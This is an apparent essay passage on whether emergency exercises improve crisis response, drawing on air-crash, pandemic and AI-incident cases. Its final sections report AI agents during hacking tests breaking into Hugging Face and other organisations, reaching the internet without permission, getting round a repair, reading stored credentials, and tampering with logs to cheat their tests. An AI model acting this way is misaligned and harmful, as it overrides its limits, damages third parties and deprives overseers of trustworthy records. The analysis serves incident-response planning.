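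Investigators could not tell whether firefighters would have saved anyone if the water had kept flowing. Brown had found the ambulance problem in his own plan, which he had the authority to change, but the staff in Florida had to rely on a large organisation to pass on news of a problem that also affected a truck in Iowa. Airports were also not required to test their fire equipment at full capacity, so an ordinary inspection at Sioux City could easily have missed the defect.

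### Why the same lessons keep coming back

People who doubt that organisations learn from exercises often point out that the same lessons recur every year. *Use of After Action Reports (AARs) to Promote Organizational and Systems Learning* (Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger, 2012) reviewed reports on real incidents from a national American database. According to ASPR TRACIE's summary, it identified common problems that communities could use as objectives for later exercises.

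That is a sensible use of the reports, but it's weaker evidence of failure to learn than it may seem. If one state's health department struggles to share information during a flood, and another state's struggles to do so in an epidemic, the problem has recurred without either department ignoring its own report. Finding the same fault in two successive reports from the same department would be stronger evidence.

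Even that would not prove that the department never corrects anything. Suppose Marsh Lane corrects 33 per cent of its faults each year, as in the 80 per cent column above, while 20 new ones arise because wards move and staff leave. The total will settle at about 61 faults before each exercise. Around 41 of them will be left over from earlier years, so two-thirds of each list will be old lessons, even though the hospital corrects 20 faults a year.

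Some evidence suggests that organisations ignore their own lessons. In 2013 Kevin Pollock reviewed British inquiries into emergencies since 1986 for the programme that produced JESIP, the joint working principles that later failed in Manchester. He listed recurring causes of failure, including that organisations had not acted on earlier reports and had no way of checking whether they had. But inquiries concentrate on responses that went badly, so they would turn up more ignored lessons than a random sample of responses would.

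Counts of corrected faults would be better evidence, but they are rare. The nearest figure in the literature on mass-casualty exercises comes from Ledbury and colleagues, who found that 13 of the 22 papers they reviewed (59 per cent) reported actions that organisers had taken or intended to take. This is a share of papers, not of faults corrected. A paper counted if it reported a single action, such as colour-coded clothing to show who had which role, and some didn't say what the action was. Intended actions also counted, and the table above shows how many of those may fail.

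The figure may also be too low, because some of the other nine groups may have corrected faults after submitting their papers, or left out small fixes such as a new hose. Ledbury and colleagues argue that all such papers should report what changed. I agree, and it would be even more useful if authors had to report again a year later how many faults they had found, corrected and retested.

### Are some plans written mainly for show?

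So far I have assumed that organisations want to correct their faults but sometimes fail to. But in *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argues that organisations write some plans mainly to convince others, and often themselves, that they can control a danger nobody knows how to control. He calls these plans "fantasy documents". His examples include plans for cleaning up enormous oil spills, evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident and protecting civilians in a nuclear war.

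Clarke thinks the planners may sincerely believe in their plans. They have little or no experience of the event, so they compare it with something familiar. They may see an evacuation from radiation, for example, as an ordinary evacuation with more cars. The comparison makes the plan seem reasonable to regulators, who have no relevant experience either.

One of Clarke's cases involves the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska four months before the Sioux City crash. The oil companies had a plan for a spill about three-quarters as large. But the barge that should have carried the clean-up equipment was out of service, and crews recovered only a small part of the oil. A surprise drill would have revealed that the barge was out of service, but it might not have shown that the whole plan was unrealistic, because nobody can spill millions of gallons of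 oil for practice.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland extends the argument to reports written after disasters. In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009), he argues that officials often produce "lessons learned" reports to prove that they have done something, and that these reports may have little to do with the real causes. The reports are generally ignored after publication, and because extreme events are rare, it is difficult to test whether anybody has learned the lessons. His argument implies that a written lesson is not evidence of learning.

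Allan McConnell and Lynn Drennan put more weight on practical obstacles. In *Mission Impossible?* (2006), they argue that crises are unlikely and preparing for them is expensive, so preparation competes with everyday services for money. Planners need to sort threats into neat categories, but real crises don't fit them. A good plan also depends on cooperation between public, private and voluntary organisations that are used to working separately. They warn that exercises are costly and can produce a symbolic readiness that doesn't match what the organisation could do.

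Sioux City shows that planners can overcome at least some of these obstacles. Its plan covered any event with mass casualties, not just plane crashes, and dozens of separate agencies worked under it. But it is a poor counterexample to Clarke, because planes had crashed near airports many times before and planners knew roughly how many ambulances they needed and what the injuries would be. Clarke's theory applies best where nobody has that kind of knowledge. There, an exercise can make things worse, because its designers will probably build the plan's assumptions into the scenario and then find that the plan works.

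It's often hard for outsiders to tell whether an organisation runs exercises only to look prepared or wants to fix the faults it finds but loses track of them, because both produce long lists of lessons and few corrections. One clue is the wording of the findings. "Communication between agencies should be strengthened" commits nobody to a specific action, so a manager could claim to have done it the next day. If the finding is "Install a second phone line in the control room by June", others can see whether it was done. Another clue is whether the organisation has ever corrected something expensive, since people who only wanted to look prepared would usually stop at the cheap fixes.

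### The value of a plan that nobody follows

Defenders of planning have a good reply to the sceptics, which Dwight Eisenhower expressed in 1957 as "plans are worthless, but planning is everything". On this view, planning is still useful even if the real event departs from the plan, because the people who wrote and tested it have learned what resources they have and how to work together.

Brown seems to agree. *The Plan*, a National History Day student project, quotes him as saying, "What really made a difference was that group of people knowing each other". He added that the plan gave them a basis. Several parts of the response also departed from the plan. The fire trucks had lined up along one runway and had to move when the plane approached another. Marian Health Center had twice its usual staff, and its medical director decided on the spot to send a small team to meet each ambulance. According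 to Haynes, each team stayed with its patient until the hospital admitted or discharged them.

I find this convincing up to a point. A medical director who already knows how the plan handles arriving patients can see more easily what to change when forty extra doctors turn up. But Ralph Reeder, one of the hospital's two neurosurgeons, had moved to the city two weeks earlier and told Strauss that he knew perhaps seven local physicians. He had been through mass-casualty simulations elsewhere but had taken no part in Sioux City's planning. He still treated serious head and spine injuries that day, so at least some of the work depended on general skill.

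If the benefit comes mainly from planning together, it should also be hard to copy. The Los Angeles Times' *Sioux City Crash Survivors Return to Face Their Fears* reports that Sioux City's plan became a model for more than 100 communities. A community that only changed the names in the document would have missed what Brown considered most important, though it might still have picked up useful ideas, such as calling neighbouring communities before the plane lands.

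This reply can be used to excuse almost any exercise. Defenders can credit planning if the plan works, and if everyone abandons it, they can say that planning made people able to improvise. They should therefore say in advance what they expect people to gain and then measure it, for example by asking whether duty officers can name their counterparts in other agencies. Improvisation also can't fix some faults, such as the blocked hose at Sioux City, which the firefighters could not have cleared by knowing one another better.

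### How to check whether anyone acted on the findings

In the best cases, the people who found the fault also had the power to correct it. This was true of Brown, and of the Manchester hospitals after Exercise Socrates, whereas correcting the faults that Winchester Accord exposed required several services to agree. Specific findings also seem more likely to lead to corrections than general ones, and it helps if the date of the next test is already set. But these patterns come from a handful of cases, and we would see the same patterns if the corrected faults were simply easier to fix, even if good management made no difference.

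A large budget doesn't seem to be essential. A National Academies study of airport exercises treats Denver International Airport as the "gold standard" for designing and evaluating exercises and using their lessons. But it also found effective practices at much smaller airports, including a general aviation airport, and concluded that other airports could adapt these practices to their own size.

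Retesting works best when it becomes routine. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the shared emergency radio worked at only three of the area's 15 hospitals, because hardly anyone had tested it. The hospitals then began testing it every day. A daily check takes minutes and doesn't depend on anyone remembering what went wrong years earlier.

An outsider, such as a journalist or a regulator, could learn a lot by comparing the report on an exercise held two or three years ago with the organisation's current list of corrections. The outsider should pick ten findings at random, because managers asked to choose will pick the ones they corrected. For each finding, the outsider can ask who was responsible, what it cost and when somebody last tested the change. The outsider can then check some of the changes directly. If the organisation says it has installed a phone line, for example, the outsider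 can ring it at three in the morning.

Checking ten findings at random is enough to expose a bad record, but not to distinguish a good record from a perfect one. If the organisation had corrected only half of its faults, there is about a one in 1,000 chance that all ten would turn out to be corrected. If it had corrected 80 per cent, the chance rises to about one in nine.

None of this is possible if the report is secret. In the blog post *Pandemic Exercises*, Holdeman, a former emergency manager, asks what the benefit of an exercise is if nothing changes, and criticises British officials for keeping quiet about the results of Exercise Cygnus, a pandemic exercise. Secrecy can be justified, because a list of uncorrected faults in an airport's defences would help an attacker. But an auditor could read the list in private and publish only how many faults were found, corrected and retested.

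Publishing those numbers would tempt organizers to make them look better, since the easiest way to correct a higher share of faults is to record fewer, or to choose a scenario that doesn't reveal the difficult ones. Auditors should be at least as suspicious of a short, fully completed list as of a long one with many items outstanding. They should also sometimes run a small unannounced test of something that isn't on the list.

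## Did countries that had rehearsed a pandemic do better against COVID-19?

Better-prepared countries may have lost fewer people to COVID-19, but studies disagree, and they don't establish that exercises reduced deaths. Many of the problems that arose in the pandemic had already appeared in large American and British exercises, but governments had left many of them unfixed. Taiwan and South Korea did very well, but both had fought a dangerous coronavirus before, so it is hard to tell how much their rehearsals helped.

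### Why COVID-19 is a useful test

COVID-19 tested almost every country's preparation at about the same time. Thornton, Iannotti and colleagues (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness*, cite a 2018 World Health Organization (WHO) survey in which 42 of the 104 countries that completed it had exercised their pandemic influenza plans in the previous five years. Of those 42, 86 per cent had used tabletop exercises.

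The crisis was also only partly familiar. Influenza and COVID-19 both spread through the air and fill hospitals, so plans for masks, extra beds and school closures apply to both. But doctors already had antiviral drugs for influenza and manufacturers made a new vaccine for it every year, while nobody had an approved vaccine for any human coronavirus.

Even a worldwide sample is fairly small, though. A comparison of death rates in the 42 countries and the other 62 would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.56 standard deviations. A smaller benefit could still have saved many lives. The countries that exercised probably also differed from the rest in wealth and in how accurately they counted deaths.

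### Did better-prepared countries have fewer deaths?

Most researchers have instead used the Global Health Security Index, which scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on epidemic preparedness. The first edition, published in October 2019, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Two years later, the United States had the world's highest death toll, at more than 700,000 (Patel and Sridhar, 2021, *Toward better pandemic preparedness*). The United Kingdom had seven times the 20,000 deaths that its chief scientific adviser had said would be a good outcome.

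Robert Tucker Omberg and Alex Tabarrok (2022) checked whether countries with higher preparedness scores had fewer infections or deaths, or a shorter pandemic. They found almost no benefit from any kind of preparedness. Tabarrok wrote a blog post about the paper, Marginal Revolution's *Is it Possible to Prepare for a Pandemic?* (2023), and his short answer was "No". Joseph Dieleman, who worked on another study of the question, says in Devex's *How did pandemic preparedness measures get it so wrong* that "we tortured the data looking for a relationship".

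Some early studies found more deaths in better-prepared countries, but the result depended on when researchers looked. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between index scores and deaths per head was 0.52. It had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths. Rich countries with busy airports may have caught the virus sooner. They also tend to have older populations and more complete records of deaths.

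Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for under-reporting and age in 183 countries. To address under-reporting, they used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. To adjust for age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number of people who would have died there if COVID-19 had killed each age group at the American rate. Countries with higher index scores tended to have slightly more excess deaths before the age adjustment (a correlation of 0.11) but fewer after it (−0.39).

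The table shows how much the mortality ratio changed with each extra five points on the index or one of its parts, after adjusting for income per head. The first set of estimates comes from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research centre.

| Score | Source of death estimates | Change in mortality ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole index | IHME | −0.21 | −0.35 to −0.08 |
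| Whole index | WHO | 0.07 | −0.05 to 0.12 |
| Whole index | The Economist | 0.01 | −0.05 to 0.08 |
| Government effectiveness | IHME | −0.21 | −0.32 to −0.10 |
| Exercising response plans | IHME | −0.11 | −0.29 to 0.06 |

The worldwide average ratio was 1.79, so a fall of 0.21 is about 12 per cent. That would be a substantial benefit, but it disappeared when the researchers used the other two sets of estimates, from WHO and The Economist. Ledesma and colleagues note that these rely more on official counts of COVID-19 deaths, which are more likely to be incomplete in badly prepared countries. This is a reasonable defence of the main result, but the benefit is still not well established, because it depends on which estimates are used. Another reason for caution is that some of the researchers came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index.

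Earlier studies may have missed a real benefit of preparedness because they grouped islands with other countries. *The Global Health Security Index*, a summary of a 2025 study by Boyd, Baker and Wilson, reports separate analyses of 47 island and 142 non-island jurisdictions. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people, against 193 elsewhere, and their scores on the index made no meaningful difference to their death rates. Some islands with weak health systems had kept the virus out by closing their borders, which would make preparedness look useless in a worldwide comparison. Among the non-islands, after adjusting for income and corruption, a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 could expect 26.7 fewer if its score was 10 points higher.

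Wealth is harder to account for. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that across 59 countries, higher preparedness scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But advanced economies scored about 10.5 points higher than emerging ones and also had fewer excess deaths, so this link would appear across all 59 countries even if preparedness made no difference within either group. When Jang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the link weakened and was not statistically significant in most years.

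They conclude that the index works better as a sign of a country's general capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries. They may be right, but splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real effect harder to detect. Their sample also included few poor countries, because they needed complete monthly death records.

These studies agree most about the part of the index called "risk environment", which had the strongest link with lower mortality in all three. It covers things like government effectiveness, inequality and public confidence, most of which a health ministry can't improve by holding exercises. Springer Nature Communities' *Are we prepared for the next pandemic?* argues that preparedness measures fail mainly because they don't adequately capture political leadership and trust, and that capacity helps little unless somebody uses it. It also warns that comparing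 countries at a single point in time is a poor way to measure a policy's effect.

### What the score for exercises adds

We can learn little about exercises from these overall results, because exercises are such a small part of the index. According to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, a study of African countries, "exercising response plans" counts for 13.7 per cent of the response category. If the index's six categories had equal weight, a country that went from the worst possible score for exercises to the best would gain about 2.3 points out of 100.

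Ledesma and colleagues tested this score separately and found no statistically significant link with deaths, but the result is too uncertain to show that exercises failed. The estimate implies that a country scoring 25 points higher for exercising would have a mortality ratio 0.55 lower, a reduction equal to nearly a third of the worldwide average. The interval runs from 1.45 lower to 0.30 higher, so it includes both a large benefit and a modest harm. The estimate for exercising plans was slightly larger than the one for having them (−0.11 against −0.07), though only the second was significant.

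Better statistics would not fully solve the problem, because the score is based on a single sub-indicator. Like a count of hospital exercises, the score can't show how good the exercises were or whether they were followed up.

### What Crimson Contagion and Cygnus predicted

Individual exercises give a better idea of what rehearsal achieved. Crimson Contagion, held in 2019, was the largest exercise the US health department had run. Thornton and colleagues report that it involved 12 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, air travellers spread a respiratory virus from China, and planners expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

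The exercise found that the federal government lacked the money to respond to a severe influenza pandemic, that agencies were confused about who would lead, and that manufacturers could not meet the demand for protective equipment. All of these problems were relevant to COVID-19 a few months later. The draft report dates from October 2019, which left very little time to build factories or change the law. But an exercise in Dallas had already identified the shortage of protective equipment in 2006, and so had Clade X, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held in Washington in 2018.

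Britain had much longer to act. Exercise Cygnus, held in October 2016, had 950 participants and was based on an imagined influenza virus from Thailand. Between 70 and 90 per cent of participants agreed that it had achieved its aim of assessing the country's preparedness. Two of its 22 lessons were that the education department should study the effects of closing schools and that health officials should make clear who would get protective equipment from the national stockpile.

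Some of these lessons had already emerged nine years earlier from Winter Willow, a 2007 British exercise with more than 5,000 participants, which led to calls for more work on school closures and on the surge in demand for masks. Officials may have done some of this work in the meantime, but Cygnus raised the same subjects again. The government also refused to publish the Cygnus report until October 2020, five months after a newspaper had obtained a copy.

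Exercises sometimes led to action. Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump* (2020) describes Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack. Soon afterwards the US government committed to a national supply of smallpox vaccine, though the anthrax attacks that autumn probably influenced that decision more. The vaccine was no help against a coronavirus. Congress also passed a law in 2006, partly in response to such exercises, which was more useful because it aimed to improve the response to health emergencies in general.

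### What the exercises missed

The most damaging early failure in the United States involved testing. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began sending test kits to public health laboratories on 6 February 2020, and within three days many laboratories reported that the kits didn't work. Some laboratories had developed their own tests but had to wait until 29 February for permission to use them. Kelly Wroblewski, who represented public health laboratories and had taken part in Crimson Contagion, told Scientific American that testing was "often overlooked in these simulations".

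The exercises also had not explored what would happen if the White House sidelined its own public health agency. Participants had often dealt with confusion and with disputes between federal and state leaders, but they generally assumed that the people in charge would want to use the plan. An exercise without that assumption would also have been awkward to run, and officials who work for a president are unlikely to organise one.

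Two earlier exercises had anticipated some features of COVID-19. In Clade X, half of those infected had few or no symptoms, so the virus spread unnoticed. Event 201, held in New York in October 2019, was about a new coronavirus. But both were one-day discussions among prominent people that gave laboratories and local health departments no practice, and the large government exercises were about influenza.

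That choice affected which part of a pandemic people practised. Winter Willow's scenario began when the virus was already spreading widely abroad and had reached Britain. The scenario for Silver Swan, a series of Scottish tabletop exercises in 2015, began about six weeks after Scotland's first cases. Participants therefore practised coping with large numbers of patients, and had little reason to practise finding the first few and tracing their contacts. This made sense for influenza, which usually spreads too fast for contact tracing to stop it. But countries that traced contacts and isolated infected people early could hold COVID-19 back for months.

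Britain had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak once, in Exercise Alice, a February 2016 tabletop exercise on Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). The exercise's report recommended that officials compare quarantine with self-isolation for different kinds of contact. But Britain continued to plan mainly for influenza, and in 2024 the public inquiry into COVID-19 concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

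Little evidence suggests that practising for influenza left countries worse off than not practising. Work on hospital surges, staff absence and protective equipment was also relevant to COVID-19. The greater danger was that a government could treat its influenza plan as a plan for any pandemic, and a successful exercise would make that mistake easier to make.

### Was it the exercises or the earlier outbreaks?

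Taiwan is the favourite example of people who support exercises. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), also caused by a coronavirus, killed more than 70 people there in 2003. The government then reorganised its emergency response and, according to J. Stephen Morrison, a health policy specialist who spoke to Scientific American, held outbreak exercises every year for the next 17 years. In South Korea, Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) killed 38 people in 2015.

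The death counts below come from Niskanen Center's *Incapacitated*, and the rates use approximate populations.

| Place | Confirmed COVID-19 deaths in 2020 | Deaths per million people | Earlier SARS or MERS outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | nearly 350,000 | about 1,050 | A few cases |
| Australia | just over 900 | about 35 | A few cases |
| Japan | fewer than 3,500 | under 28 | None |
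| South Korea | just over 900 | about 17 | MERS, 2015 |
| Taiwan | 7 | 0.3 | SARS, 2003 |

Taiwan and South Korea had serious earlier outbreaks and did best, but Japan and Australia also did far better than the United States without having had one. An earlier outbreak didn't guarantee a good result either. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, which still had more than 15,000 COVID-19 deaths in 2020. Geography may also have helped, since Taiwan and Australia are islands and South Korea's only land border is closed.

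Rose, Paterra and colleagues (2021), in *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security*, made a more systematic comparison. Countries that had reported at least one case of SARS or MERS before 2019 had significantly fewer excess deaths up to 300 days after their first COVID-19 case. By day 500 the difference was no longer significant. The analysis also accounted for each country's score for exercising, so experience seems to have had a benefit that this score doesn't measure. But a single case is very little experience, and this threshold puts the United States in the same group as Taiwan.

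A real outbreak can frighten politicians into spending money and make the public more willing to wear masks and accept quarantine, which an exercise rarely does. After MERS, South Korea changed its rules so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. The new rules would have helped in 2020 even if nobody had rehearsed. American laboratories spent much of February 2020 waiting for this kind of permission. Morrison doubts whether simulations alone can persuade governments to make such changes.

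South Korea also offers one of the clearest examples of a useful exercise. In December 2019, its disease control agency held a tabletop exercise about a family who returned from China with pneumonia of unknown cause. The experts worked out how to identify an unfamiliar coronavirus and test for it, and they used the method when the first real patients arrived a few weeks later. The timing was very lucky, but the choice of subject was less so, because MERS had taught the agency to worry about coronaviruses while many other countries were still rehearsing influenza.

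The effect of exercises is hard to separate from the effect of experience with earlier outbreaks, and trying to separate them is partly a mistake. If SARS led Taiwan to hold exercises and the exercises improved its response, both contributed, and a statistical analysis that holds exercises constant would remove part of the effect of SARS. It would be more useful to compare countries that had the same outbreak but rehearsed different amounts afterwards. However, few countries have had a large outbreak of SARS or MERS, so there may never be enough for a convincing answer.

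## Which benefits of exercising would carry over to a novel AI crisis?

Tested plans would probably carry over best, as long as they cover tasks that depend little on the AI system involved, such as stopping a test or reaching an official at the weekend. Relationships between AI developers, other companies and governments should help too. Familiarity with a particular scenario should help least, because the next incident may be quite different. Most of this is inference from other emergencies. Organisations have begun to rehearse AI crises, but the published accounts don't show that anyone responded better afterwards. The real AI incidents of 2026 are better evidence of missing arrangements than of the value of practice.

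### The AI exercises held so far

In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran a four-hour tabletop exercise about a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reports that more than 50 AI experts took part, from US and foreign governments and companies including OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. CISA did not disclose the scenario. One of its officials said the exercise helped the agency work out whom to contact at the companies, and helped the companies work out whom to contact in government. CISA also planned to use the lessons in a playbook for AI security incidents, which it published in January 2025. The exercise may therefore have contributed to a better plan, but the playbook's publication isn't evidence that anyone responded differently.

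RAND, an American research organisation, has run an exercise that is closer to a loss of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of this two-hour tabletop exercise, called Robot Insurgency, the first in spring 2025. Participants played the US president's most senior security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second half, set a week later, participants learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take control of factories.

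Participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI system had acted on its own, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before it spread. The government could hardly do both, so participants looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered. All four groups also wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but doubted that the government could.

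Notetakers recorded what participants discussed and what they wished they had, but nobody scored their decisions. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and only 17 were current or former government officials. This design was reasonable for research into what a government might need, but it gave little practice to the people who would have to respond. RAND plans further runs in which participants criticise a ready-made playbook, which would come closer to testing a plan.

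Serving officials also took part in three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In these sessions, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented government-backed AI model, for large numbers of cyberattacks. Halfway through, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

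The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. The scenario was about criminals misusing AI, but both difficulties could easily arise in a loss-of-control crisis too.

Like Robot Insurgency, these sessions recorded what people discussed rather than how well they performed. Shamir and colleagues report no later change in practice, though their report came out only in July 2026. Shorter formats also exist. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, has a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system. All of these are closer to group interviews than to training. They are a good way to find out what senior people think is missing, but they can't show whether a duty engineer on a night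 shift would stop a dangerous test.

### Who noticed the incidents of 2026, and how fast

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, some of the AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had seen early signs in late May, when agents left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission. On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused a server to fail, OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders in charge of it did not know how significant the earlier messages were. Engineers rebuilt the server and the tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

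Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blogger's summary, explains that the agents entered Hugging Face's main systems on Saturday 11 July and that the company cut off their access on the Monday. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a worried customer asking whether the attacker had taken its data.

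OpenAI discovered its role in the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. On 19 July, its monitoring raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which was a separate incident. Investigating that alert led OpenAI to discover its connection to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. It told Hugging Face that day, nine days after the agents had entered Hugging Face's main systems, and told the public on 21 July. Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their records, so someone would probably have made the connection eventually.

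The response on 19 July was also slow. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. Meanwhile, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security tools. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under that rule, a responder who received the alert immediately would have paused the tests by 12:33.

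OpenAI already had a written plan for AI safety incidents. Neither of its two accounts mentions rehearsing the plan, so it is unknown whether staff had ever practised using it. OpenAI employees had attended CISA's exercise two years earlier, but nothing published connects them with the July response. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), security specialist Jake Williams calls the company's failure to add monitoring after the first signs "nothing short of negligence".

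Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reveals two problems that a good exercise might have found. The company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this had not always happened. Its staff also tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers. A tabletop exercise would probably have missed this second problem, because someone would have said "we'll analyse the logs with AI" and moved on. To find it, staff would have had to submit realistic logs to the models.

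OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing about 141,000 test runs on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. It began notifying the organisations on Monday 27 July, and three days later it was still trying to reach one of them. The other two had noticed nothing, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

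The review missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September after widening its search to 481 million transcripts, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported on 4 August that Claude took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). These accounts don't cover whether anybody had rehearsed such a response. METR, an independent evaluator, may be able to find out, because Anthropic has agreed to let it see transcripts and question employees.

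In most of these cases, the longest delay came before anyone at the developer recognised the problem. Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest incidents. Once it looked, it found three of them in a day and took another three days to contact the victims. In an exercise that begins with a confirmed attack, staff practise only the response after the problem is recognised, which was the faster part. OpenAI's disclosure probably did more to uncover the Claude incidents than a tabletop exercise would have.

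The incidents also only partly test how well people would respond to a loss of control. OpenAI's agents acted outside its control for weeks, but engineers stopped them once they tried. A system that kept running despite attempts to stop it would be harder to handle, and no published incident shows how well people would respond to one.

### How an AI crisis differs from a bombing

The first sign of an AI crisis may look like an ordinary fault, as OpenAI's failed server did, whereas a bomb explosion is obvious. Practice in recognizing such signs should help, because people rarely see a real one. Suppose a developer's monitoring produces ten severe alerts a week, of which one in 500 is real. That is about one real incident a year, so if 12 engineers split the alerts equally, each will face a real one about every 12 years. An unannounced test alert every month would give each engineer practice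 about once a year. Some of the tests should turn out to be harmless, so that staff don't just learn to raise the alarm every time.

A plan with a clear threshold should help more than practice alone, because even an engineer who started last week can follow it. But false alarms could weaken the plan. If engineers couldn't dismiss two of those ten weekly alerts within 30 minutes, they would pause research unnecessarily twice a week, and managers would be tempted to relax the rule. Relationships matter less at this stage. The OpenAI team that saw the signs in May worked for the same company as the leaders who needed to know about them, and a duty to report such signs would be more reliable than depending on whether they knew each other.

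AI agents can also act very fast. Jeff Brown, another specialist quoted by IANS, notes that the agents went from one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. The whole attack unfolded over days, though, so people still had time to intervene. Deciding in advance who may stop a test could save responders hours, while familiarity with the procedure might save minutes. Knowing the right person at another company is faster than searching for a contact, provided that person is awake. OpenAI eventually wants to shut down severe cases automatically. Staff would then need to test the automatic shutdown regularly, as Oklahoma City's hospitals test their shared radio, and practise what to do if it fails.

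Unlike a bomb, an AI system may adapt to the response. After OpenAI rebuilt its server on 6 July, the agents found another way onto the internet within about two days. They were mostly trying to cheat on their tests, not to defeat the engineers, but the repair still looked complete when it wasn't. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) also reports that agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their cheating, so responders may not be able to trust their own records.

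Familiarity could do harm in a novel AI crisis. Staff whose exercises always end when they apply the first fix may restart a dangerous test too soon, just as residents of Unosumai fled to the building where they had held their drills. To reduce this risk, organisers could have somebody play the AI system and look for a way around each response. An AI system with access to a company's files might also read its tested plan. The company could keep the plan somewhere the system can't reach, but staff would then need practice in finding it. If responders doubt their own logs, their relationships with staff at another company give them a second source of information, though that company's logs may be unreliable too.

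Responders may also lose their normal communications. In July the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, and one of the Robot Insurgency groups pointed out that a rogue AI system would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. Habit makes this worse, because people under pressure go back to the channels they know, as some did in Boston. Personal ties help a little, since two people who have worked together can ask each other questions that an impostor could not answer. The best protection is probably a separate phone system and a printed list of numbers that staff have tried.

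Authority is more divided in an AI crisis than after most bombings. A developer can stop its own models but can't inspect another company's servers, while a government may be able to order both companies to act but has to rely on them for information. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence, and they put it together only when they compared notes. Relationships should help most when authority and information are divided like this, and exercises can build them between organisations that seldom meet. Liaison posts could provide some of the same benefit, as they did in wildfires, and would remain when staff change.

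But a friendly contact can't remove a conflict of interest. A developer may delay calling the government if it expects lawsuits. In the European exercises, the government had to admit it was wrong to back FlowGPT's developer in order to act against the company. A legal requirement to report incidents by a fixed deadline would help in such cases, and an exercise could show whether the person on duty knows about it.

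Finally, developers replace their models within months. Anthropic found that three of its models behaved differently when they saw signs that they were attacking real organisations. The oldest carried on, another concluded again that it was in a simulation, and the newest eventually stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three cases, but staff who had practised only with the newest model might have expected the others to stop too.

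What people learn about one model's behavior can therefore become useless even if they remember it perfectly. Relationships don't depend on the model, and plans depend on it only in part. A list of who can make which decision should stay valid for several generations of models, but the technical instructions for stopping a model may go out of date with the next change to the company's servers. Staff should probably retest those instructions whenever a new model arrives, even if they held their annual exercise the month before.

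### The first 24 hours of an invented incident

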